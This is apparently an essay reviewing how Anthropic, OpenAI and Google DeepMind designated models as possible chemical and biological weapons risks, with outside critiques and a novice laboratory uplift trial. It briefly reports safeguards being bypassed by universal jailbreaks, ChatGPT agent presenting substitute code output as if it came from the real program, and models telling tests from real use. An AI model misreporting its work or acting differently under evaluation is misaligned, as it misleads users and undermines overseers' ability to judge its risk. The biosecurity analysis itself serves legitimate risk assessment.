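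The calculation also adds together losses that fall on different people. The developer and its customers bear the burden of the safeguards, while almost all the damage from an attack would fall on everyone else. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore wait longer than it should, unless it expected an attack to bring lawsuits, regulation or disgrace.

A third option is to delay the model's release until the tests are finished. Anthropic had done this for 10 days with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a proper trial with people would take much longer. A precautionary designation lets the company start selling the model immediately, so it can be commercially attractive as well as cautious.

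The safeguards also affect legitimate users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that detected biology and chemistry topics, and its apps sent the affected requests to an older Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made these classifiers broad and hard to evade so that it could launch sooner. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It kept the restrictions on dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic considered most of what the original classifiers stopped to be harmless.

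### A provisional label with no end date

A developer can keep a provisional status in place for as long as it likes. Once the safeguards exist, extending them to the next model takes little work, while finding out what the model can really do is slow and expensive. A developer could therefore treat its models as dangerous for years without stating whether they are. But a health ministry deciding how much vaccine to stockpile, or a legislature considering whether to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, needs to know whether an untrained person with a chatbot can now make a biological weapon.

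Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, is an early example. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) placed the model, like Opus 4, under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure". Anthropic's policy required a full set of tests only for a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one to have them, which meant an improvement equivalent to at least four times the computing power, or six months of accumulated refinements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic still ran some automated tests, mainly to confirm that the model was below ASL-4, but it held no trials with people and no expert red-teaming. It also corrected an error in the DNA-screening scores it had published in May. Anthropic had raised the possibility of a return to ASL-2 that same month, but it did not run the tests on Opus 4.1 that might have justified one.

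The best defence of this is that the answer would have changed very little, because the safeguards were already running. Anthropic could put its testers to better use on the next threshold, where a positive result would require new protections. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of a later Claude model, describes tests that have moved on to whether the model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work. Newer models would also have overtaken the tested one by the time a long trial finished.

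That is a good reason to add safeguards without waiting for proof, but a weaker reason to leave the question open afterwards, because the developer still has to decide how strict the safeguards should be. Anthropic faced that decision when it loosened the blocks on Fable 5, and measuring how much the model helps novices would have given the decision a firmer basis. The defence also doesn't help the health ministry.

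### Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind withdrew its doubt about Deep Think within four months. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It gave this finding a single sentence and did not describe the analysis, so outsiders do not know what resolved the company's doubt.

In September, after raising the doubt about Deep Think but before resolving it, Google also rewrote the threshold. The August definition was based on how much the model increased a low-resourced actor's ability. Under the new one, a model reaches the threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help in set scenarios to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This covers more people, but the test is now expected harm rather than ability. A model that made a very unlikely attack nine times as likely would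 greatly increase an attacker's ability, but it might add little expected harm if hardly anyone would try the attack or if it would still usually fail. Google did not specify which definition it used to clear Deep Think, though the order of its account suggests the old one.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN weapons under the new framework, which Google described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The model was no weaker than Deep Think on the multiple-choice tests. Google reported statistically significant improvements on LAB-Bench and no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test. But its red-teamers found "minimal uplift" over web searches, mostly in time saved, whereas the experts who tested Deep Think had found substantial uplift in some parts of the process. The lower status therefore reflects both a different finding and a different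 definition, and the published account does not show how much each contributed.

Google kept protections in place for Gemini 3 Pro and called this a precautionary approach. When it cannot exclude that a model has reached a CCL, it now formally designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds protections accordingly. In August, it had no formal name for this uncertain status.

Google resolved its designation and kept its safeguards, which weakens the case for leaving a designation open. But Google did not publish its analysis, so only people who already trust the company can treat the question as settled.

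### GPT-5

Three weeks after deciding to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI did the same for gpt-5-thinking in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August. It again had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition, and it again called the decision precautionary. OpenAI listed gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, which it had rated below High in April. Its main line of reasoning models had gone from just below the threshold to being treated as above it in less than four months, though no published test showed a model crossing it.

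The phrase "definitive evidence" would fit a company that had found almost nothing or one that had found strong but incomplete signs. OpenAI neither confirmed nor withdrew the High designation with GPT-5, and the phrase doesn't show which way the company was leaning.

OpenAI did change its safeguards with the release of GPT-5. It had previously trained its models either to help fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on whether the request broke its rules. It considered this a poor fit for biology, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous. It trained the GPT-5 models to judge the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent, so they could answer sensitive questions up to a certain level of detail.

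### Claude from ASL-3 to CB-1

Anthropic's designation has the longest record, and its wording changed several times, partly because the company replaced the threshold in 2026. According to *Section 2*, the unofficial notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk assessments, which the company publishes in regular reports.

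Anthropic now assesses its models against two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability, CB-1 and CB-2. According to its Transparency Hub, which summarises each model's tests, CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damage" (Anthropic, 2026). CB-2 originally covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert support to develop weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic often summarises the two levels as non-novel weapons and novel weapons. CB-1 closely resembles the old CBRN-3 threshold but excludes radiological and nuclear weapons.

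| Date | Claude model | Anthropic's wording on the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities" |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Released "under the ASL-3 Standard" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Protections "for CB-1 risks" |
| April and May 2026 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Deployed "under CB-1 capabilities" |
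| June 2026 | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Treated "as having 'CB-1' capabilities" |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | "We think it is capable of significantly helping" people with basic backgrounds |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | "We treat it as having that capability" |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Treated "as having CB-1 capabilities" |
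| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | "We treat it as meeting our CB-1 threshold" |

Most of these phrases describe how Anthropic treats a model, but a few come close to a finding about what the model can do. Anthropic wrote that it thought Sonnet 5 could provide the help that defines CB-1. In June it wrote that Mythos 5 had abilities in areas including biology that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". The unofficial notes on Mythos Preview list CB-1 under the heading "Threshold Likely Crossed", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own summary of that model makes.

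Anthropic's later statements were less firm. In its summary of Opus 5 in July, and again for Fable 5.1 in September, it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether *any* model passes the threshold. That includes the models it had earlier described more firmly. Perhaps the company believes its recent models are probably above CB-1 but does not consider this proven. In its latest statement, the Opus 5.5 card of 22 September, Anthropic again wrote only that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, without concluding that the model has them.

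Anthropic usually supports the designation by comparing a new model with earlier ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 because the model is broadly as capable as predecessors that it "conservatively treated" the same way. These comparisons trace back to Opus 4, whose status Anthropic had not determined. This reasoning is a sound basis for safeguards, since a stronger model needs at least as much protection as a weaker one. The blogger thezvi agreed for the same reason in *Claude Opus 5*. But the eleven announcements all rest on one assumption, so together they are no stronger as evidence than that assumption.

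Anthropic also extended the designation to smaller models. In May 2025, it kept Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because it could still rule out serious uplift. It released Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026 after automated tests and a comparison with Opus 4.6. By October, it was treating Haiku 5.5, its small model for high-volume work, as CB-1 based on automated tests alone.

Anthropic slightly raised its estimate of the remaining risk over the same period. With Opus 4.7 in April, it described the catastrophic risk in this category, after safeguards, as "very low but not negligible". From Sonnet 5 in June onwards, it called the risk "low but not negligible".

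### The argument moves to CB-2

Anthropic now assumes that the lower threshold has been met and makes its inability argument about the higher one, where the argument has also become harder to support. As early as November 2025, Anthropic found that ruling out CBRN-4, the predecessor of CB-2, was "less clear" for Opus 4.5 than it would have liked. CBRN-4 concerned help that would raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic attributed part of its uncertainty to its limited understanding of such programmes and what they lack, because the information is restricted. In February 2026, the blogger thezvi agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with the decision to release that model under ASL-3, but argued that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

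Anthropic then changed the definition of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, compares the two versions. The old version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) presents it under the heading of an "updated threshold".

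The threshold looks harder to reach under the new wording, because a model can help experts a great deal without being able to replace the best of them. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of the June card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the first definition, Anthropic would have come close to conceding that the model had reached the threshold, depending on what kind of weapon the help was for, but the second definition allowed it to say this and still place the model below CB-2.

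Anthropic has been more confident in its assessments of later models. Red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 was weak at producing new ideas, strategic judgement and technical calibration, and that Opus 5.5 had not overcome these weaknesses. Opus 5.5 sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice. Anthropic concluded that neither model could replace scarce human experts.

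Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded safeguards it had built for Fable 5, which restrict biology research that could be used for harm as well as good. As in 2025, this is more protection than its finding strictly requires, but this time Anthropic does claim to have ruled the threshold out. The boundary between the two sets of safeguards is also a matter of judgement. Opus 5 has only the narrower set, although its scores on tests related to novel weapons were comparable to those of Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. When thezvi asked why Fable 5 should need the broader set if Opus 5 does not, Anthropic answered that other evidence showed Mythos 5 to be the stronger of the two in this area.

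## Outside reviews of the published evidence

Few people outside the three companies tested the new models before release. SecureBio, Deloitte and the UK AI Security Institute were among those who did, at the developers' invitation. Most of what the public knows about their findings comes from the developers' own cards. Almost everyone else who has judged the evidence has relied on those cards, on the history of weapons programmes, or on questioning models already on the market.

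### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Ho and Berg published their review for Epoch AI on 13 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so they could judge Anthropic's decision but not the later ones by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They worked from the public model cards of eight developers.

Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests reported by Anthropic for Opus 4, five by Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Pro and four by OpenAI for o3 and o4-mini. Meta wrote that it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no detail. Ho and Berg found nothing to show whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had completed such tests, so the lack of reported results from those four companies is not evidence that their models were safer.

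On most of the public multiple-choice tests, models had gone from scoring below experts in early 2023 to scoring nearly perfectly. Of the three tests that developers used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left much room for higher scores. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from July 2025, similarly reports that most of the models it covers exceeded its warning line for hazardous biological knowledge, which is based partly on the expert score of 60.5% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

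Ho and Berg did not think these scores revealed much about weapons work. The planted errors in ProtocolQA, for example, may look quite different from real laboratory mistakes, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI later kept gpt-oss below High largely because it did badly on faulty protocols. But if an attacker can look up the correct protocol, a model that can't spot a planted error might still be useful to them.

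They also criticized Anthropic's planning trial because Anthropic did not publish the rubric that Deloitte used to grade the plans. Without it, a reader can't tell what a plan that scores 63% contains or lacks.

The trial's two thresholds for significant additional risk, an uplift of five times and a "raw uplift" of 0.8, also puzzled them. They suggested that Anthropic might calculate raw uplift by subtracting the control score from the score with Claude and dividing the result by the score with Claude. That equals 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the uplift multiple, and is exactly 0.8 when *m* is 5. On this reading the two thresholds are equivalent, and no score could have reached either. The exact match favours their reading over the other plausible one, that 0.8 means an average score of 80% in the group with Claude. By their formula, Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 would be a raw uplift of about 0.6.

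Ho and Berg accepted that companies have good reason to keep some details secret, but doubted that this explained all the gaps, since the possible range of scores, for instance, would not help an attacker. They also pointed out that a company has an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result is bad for the company. They would put more trust in outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio or the research organisation RAND, but these had published only a few results.

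No one could compare the companies' models on the more realistic tests either. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would do in Anthropic's trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that trials of this kind usually cover one model at a time. It describes the uplift Anthropic measured as notable and as one factor in the ASL-3 decision. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post, presents the 2.53 multiple as "enough to trigger" ASL-3. That overstates the result's role, since it fell below Anthropic's own mark of 2.8 and the company also relied on the virology tasks and the red-teaming.

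Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 for Opus 4, because the tests left this plausible and nobody had better tests. The same case for caution applies to other models. For example, the risk would have been about as hard to rule out for o4-mini.

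Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt the whole danger. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which no written test can measure. They thought this objection had some merit but that sceptics probably overstated it, since expert virologists do not consider physical skill much more important than other obstacles. The second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. However, quite a lot of people already have access to one.

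Trials in a real laboratory would address part of this, but Ho and Berg warned that they could exaggerate the danger if the task is too simple or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. They could also understate it if they are too short or if the participants are less determined than a terrorist. That September, Anthropic conceded that quizzes are not enough and that useful tests must involve real people and a comparison with the internet.

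The same difficulty remained a year later. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which also relies on public evidence, supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model was probably below CB-2. But it finds that the conclusion depends "inordinately" on subjective and time-consuming assessments by a few experts.

### The case that the tests understate the danger

The day before Epoch AI's review appeared, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that existing safety assessments were too reassuring. In their view, the assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and they use poor tests that miss how AI can help both untrained and skilled people. RAND published a revised version of the paper in December.

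They begin their argument against the first assumption with a man who had no scientific training and still completed a difficult technical project by himself. They then review past efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses, as evidence that text can convey such work. From these examples they derive what they call "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures, and argue that a language model can describe each one. Finally, they questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They reported that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance.

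In the RAND version, Brent and McKelvey concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They called for tests built around the elements of success, but feared it might already be too late for such tests to make a difference. If they are right, the 2025 designations also came too late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already released two of the three models with ordinary safeguards.

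*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, explains that Brent and McKelvey use "tacit knowledge" to mean knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, so it stops being tacit once someone expresses it. They break the supposed tacit-knowledge barrier into separate abilities and aim to show that a model can give guidance on each. This works for advice that experienced scientists could give but seldom write down, such as how to recognise that a culture is failing. It works less well for skills that one person can describe clearly but another can acquire only by practice.

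The criticism also applies less to Anthropic's May 2025 assessment, because Anthropic did not simply assume that tacit knowledge would stop an attacker. Developers who cleared earlier models partly because nobody had shown an effect in the laboratory are more exposed to it.

### Does explosives chemistry carry over to virology?

Brent and McKelvey's example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built and detonated a bomb in Oslo in 2011. He learned what he needed mostly from the internet, obtained the inputs and made the components. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes show that he had to choose between methods, work around practical constraints and repeatedly fix problems, rather than just follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey devote a chapter to him and claim that his chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal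 viruses.

The case is good evidence against the strongest version of the tacit knowledge argument, that nobody can learn demanding laboratory work without a teacher. It is much weaker evidence about work with viruses, even if the claim about complexity is correct, because a procedure with few steps can still be hard if the person doing it can't tell which step failed. A chemist can often see or measure fairly soon whether a reaction has worked. Someone working with viruses can't see them, may wait days for a result, and has to keep living cells healthy and uncontaminated in the meantime.

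The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo points the other way. Aum had money and trained scientists, and it tried both chemical and biological weapons. It killed people with nerve gas but failed to cause mass casualties with biological agents. Its failure is only a single case, as is the one man's success, but Aum attempted both kinds of weapon, so its record bears more directly on whether skill in one carries over to the other.

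Breivik's success is also weak evidence about AI, because he had no chatbot. If a determined amateur can succeed with the internet alone, the barrier is lower than the sceptics believe, but the help a model adds could be small. Brent and McKelvey's argument also requires that many people who would give up with a search engine would succeed with a model. A single success cannot support that claim, and nobody knows how many others tried something similar and abandoned it.

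Brent and McKelvey's most relevant evidence is their conversations with the three models, which count against the idea that models in 2024 lacked the necessary information. But Brent and McKelvey asked the questions themselves, and a novice might not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. They published dialogues and no laboratory result, so it remains an inference that an untrained person could produce a live virus by following accurate instructions.

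### The case that the danger is unproven

The most thorough sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), predates the designations. It concluded that current language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with access to the internet. The review compared four studies in which people used models to plan attacks or gather information for them. These were run by Soice and colleagues (2023), Mouton and colleagues for RAND (2024), OpenAI, and Anthropic.

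| Study | Participants | Comparison with the internet alone | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI on GPT-4, 2024 | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
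| Anthropic on Claude 3, 2024 | Not specified | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

Peppin and colleagues' conclusion rests on thin evidence. They acknowledged that the studies were small and the methods immature, so a real effect could have gone undetected. They wrote in their table's caption that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the entry for Claude 3 doesn't support that, because Anthropic had not fully reported the statistics.

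They also noticed that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in most of the studies. Deloitte bought it in April 2024. Gryphon helped OpenAI write the long-form questions that OpenAI later used to test ChatGPT agent, and Deloitte graded Anthropic's planning trial and red-teamed Opus 4. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evidence was therefore less independent than it appears from the consultancies' different names.

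Peppin and colleagues' broader argument has held up better than the results they reviewed. They argued that information is only an early step toward an attack. Someone must also obtain materials, make the agent, test it and release it, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how better information changes the chance of completing those later steps. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. That figure shows how high the barriers are, but also how much the danger could grow if a model helped even a small fraction of everyone else overcome them.

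Several of the paper's contributors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models. Mistral is one of the four companies for which Ho and Berg found no information on biological testing. The incentive that Ho and Berg described applies to these companies too, though this doesn't make the paper's analysis wrong.

Peppin and colleagues did not have the 2025 results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, later raised a more fundamental objection in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that people have made the same prediction about each new technology since the 1980s, including gene editing and DNA synthesis. In her account, programmes have failed mostly because they could not build up enough practical knowledge, fit the stages together or adapt a procedure to a new place.

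Her main example is a Soviet biological weapon designed at a Russian institute, which sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed years of further testing to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions, and the whole effort took five years.

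She rejects the kind of definition that Brent and McKelvey use. Some tacit knowledge consists of tips that people can put into words, but individuals also have habits they are unaware of, and teams collectively know things that no single member does. Even a perfect list of instructions leaves this out, and a novice can't judge whether the instructions are correct. Some of the test results support her on this last point. SecureBio saw ChatGPT agent present the output of substitute code as if it came from the design program it had failed to install.

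The Soviet example is weaker evidence about terrorism than about state programmes. Stepnogorsk had to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, whereas the attacker the developers worry about might need only a small amount of something contagious. Unlike the factory's written protocols, a model can also respond to a description or even a photograph of what went wrong. That makes it a little more like the visiting team, though it cannot demonstrate techniques at the bench. The disagreement is largely about how much of the team's help came from conversation and how much from demonstration, and the historical record as she presents it doesn't separate the two.

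More recent reviews put the evidence somewhere in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) describes tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant remaining barriers for non-experts, and presents Brent and McKelvey as the dissenting view. It reports mixed evidence on laboratory tasks and suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent similarly expected trained researchers to gain more than novices. *BioTIER* (2026) treats a randomized laboratory trial as a sign of both some uplift and a gap between test scores and practical ability.

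### Why the record of attacks doesn't settle it

Sceptics often point out that biological attacks are extremely rare. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, part of a series that draws on expert interviews, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. It argues that the threat is presented in public debate as more imminent than practitioners think it is, partly because advocacy groups have an incentive to stress the worst cases.

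Rarity alone can't show that attacks are difficult, however, because it could also mean that hardly anyone tries. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the problem precise by writing risk as a product:

Risk = *N* × *P* × *H*

*N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* the harm if it does. For cyberattacks, researchers can check all three against breach reports, known software flaws and realistic exercises, and correct their estimates. For sophisticated biological attacks, *N* is effectively zero, nobody has observed *P* for a complete attack, and *H* is a hypothetical number of casualties.

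The developers' tests provide evidence about only parts of *P*. Two careful reviewers can therefore accept every published score and still reach very different estimates of the danger, with no data to show which of them is wrong.

### Support for acting early

Some reviewers focused more on the decision than on the tests. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an assessment for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, technical consultant Teran approved of OpenAI's High classification because the company had made it without definitive evidence of risk. Teran held the classification up as a model for other developers, and also praised the detailed system card and the use of outside red-teamers.

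Teran described OpenAI's rules for biological content as a traffic-light system. The product blocks direct requests for weapons help (red), usually gives only general answers on subjects with both legitimate and harmful uses (yellow), and answers basic scientific questions (green). Teran asked how well the system would withstand attempts to get around it, how OpenAI would vet researchers who need fuller access, and how fast it could detect and stop an attacker. OpenAI's system card partly answers the first question, reporting that the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks before release.

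Teran did not examine whether the test results justified the classification, and accepted OpenAI's estimate that an attacker would need to talk with the model for weeks or months. Much of the case for monitoring depends on that estimate. The assessment is therefore better evidence that biosecurity specialists welcomed the precaution than that the model was dangerous.

Governments commissioned the most official outside account, a series of reports, after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned in January that recent progress made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". Four months later, Anthropic reached the same position on Opus 4. An October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), described the evidence on biological weapons as "limited and contested" and noted that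 developers had added safeguards anyway.

By February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had listed among the previous year's main developments, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that multiple companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. They described such choices as part of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They did not judge whether the companies had chosen correctly, because the report makes no policy recommendations.

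The account carries some weight because its writing group included Ho, from Epoch AI, and three of Peppin's co-authors, Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor. All three companies also had the chance to comment as industry reviewers. The account is a careful summary that people with quite different views could accept, but it adds no new test of the models.

Bengio and colleagues warned that models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. This could make future decisions harder, because it would undermine a claim that a model is safe when tests find no dangerous ability. But it gives a developer no reason to withdraw protections it has already added.

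### Testers who spoke to the press

Confidentiality agreements limit what people with early access can disclose. In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before release. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026), he said the chatbot gave him a plan for a mass-casualty attack that included points he had not thought to ask about. The company added some protections, which he considered insufficient. He could not name the company, so his account does not show whether he tested one of the three models.

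Relman and other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations they had with AI models, some of which anyone could use. Many came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Another scientist, who stayed anonymous, asked Google's Deep Research for a complete protocol for a dangerous virus and received 8,000 words. He found the answer partly inaccurate but thought it could still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

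The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could do the laboratory work, which he compared to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He too worried more about experienced people. These opinions offer little support for the novice thresholds that the companies acted on in 2025, and somewhat more support for concern about the higher thresholds.

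Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google's biologists judged that the Gemini conversations Esvelt supplied contained only public information. A Google spokesperson said the company's newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the request for the virus protocol. OpenAI said one of the examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". The New York Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

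Neither side offered a measurement of uplift. The transcripts came largely from experts who knew what to ask, and the article does not compare them with what the same people could have found by searching. But the public availability of the information is only a partial defence, because SecureBio had found that ChatGPT agent improved on o3 mainly in collecting and combining scattered sources.

The article is more informative about safeguards. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared them to "a flimsy wooden fence". When reporters asked Claude about one agricultural threat, it refused and suggested continuing with an earlier version, which discussed the subject in some detail. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company had designed Claude to do this because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Anthropic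 therefore still used a form of the inability argument, but now to justify passing risky questions to a weaker model.

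## Trials with human novices

A laboratory trial can settle part of the argument over tacit knowledge by comparing how many untrained people succeed with a chatbot and how many succeed with the internet alone. This is the most direct evidence on uplift because the result reflects the model's mistakes, the novices' failure to notice them, and everything the novices could have found with a search engine.

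Almost no evidence from trials with human novices existed when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their decisions in 2025. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot had involved only eight people. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the first large trial, explains why in a piece published by METR (2026). That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such studies was a bigger obstacle than money, since the written test LAB-Bench cost more than the trial, at $2.9 million.

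Developers also had less reason to run trials while they could still use written tests to rule out uplift. Once those tests were no longer enough, trials took too long to replace them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the first large trial, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

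The internet-only group could use search engines, scientific papers, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post questions. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries of search results. The other group had the same resources plus the current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

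Participants attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

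Before the trial began, Active Site registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to AI models completed all three, as did five with only the internet. The table shows the rates for each task, some calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
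|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Core: cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Core: molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Core: virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and the difference there was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this result is only weak evidence.

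The Frontier Model Forum, which all three developers belong to, paid for part of the trial. The developers had an interest in a reassuring result, and their staff advised on the design. Blind assessment and a preregistered measure left little room for that interest to bias the main result.

### What nine finishers can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, which severely limits what the comparison can reveal.

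1. One person is 1.3 percentage points of the group with models. If one more had finished, the two rates would have been 6.5% and 6.6%.
2. With five finishers in the internet-only group, the trial's test would have found a significant benefit only if at least 13 people with models had finished. That is 16.9%, or about 2.6 times the internet-only rate.
3. If models really doubled the completion rate, about ten people with models would finish on average. The trial would usually miss the effect.
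4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group.

Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They estimated about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. Both groups did worse than the researchers had assumed or the forecasters and experts had predicted, and the expected gap between the groups did not appear. The result is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the researchers had planned for, but it provides little evidence about whether models double a novice's chances.

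### Signs of a smaller effect

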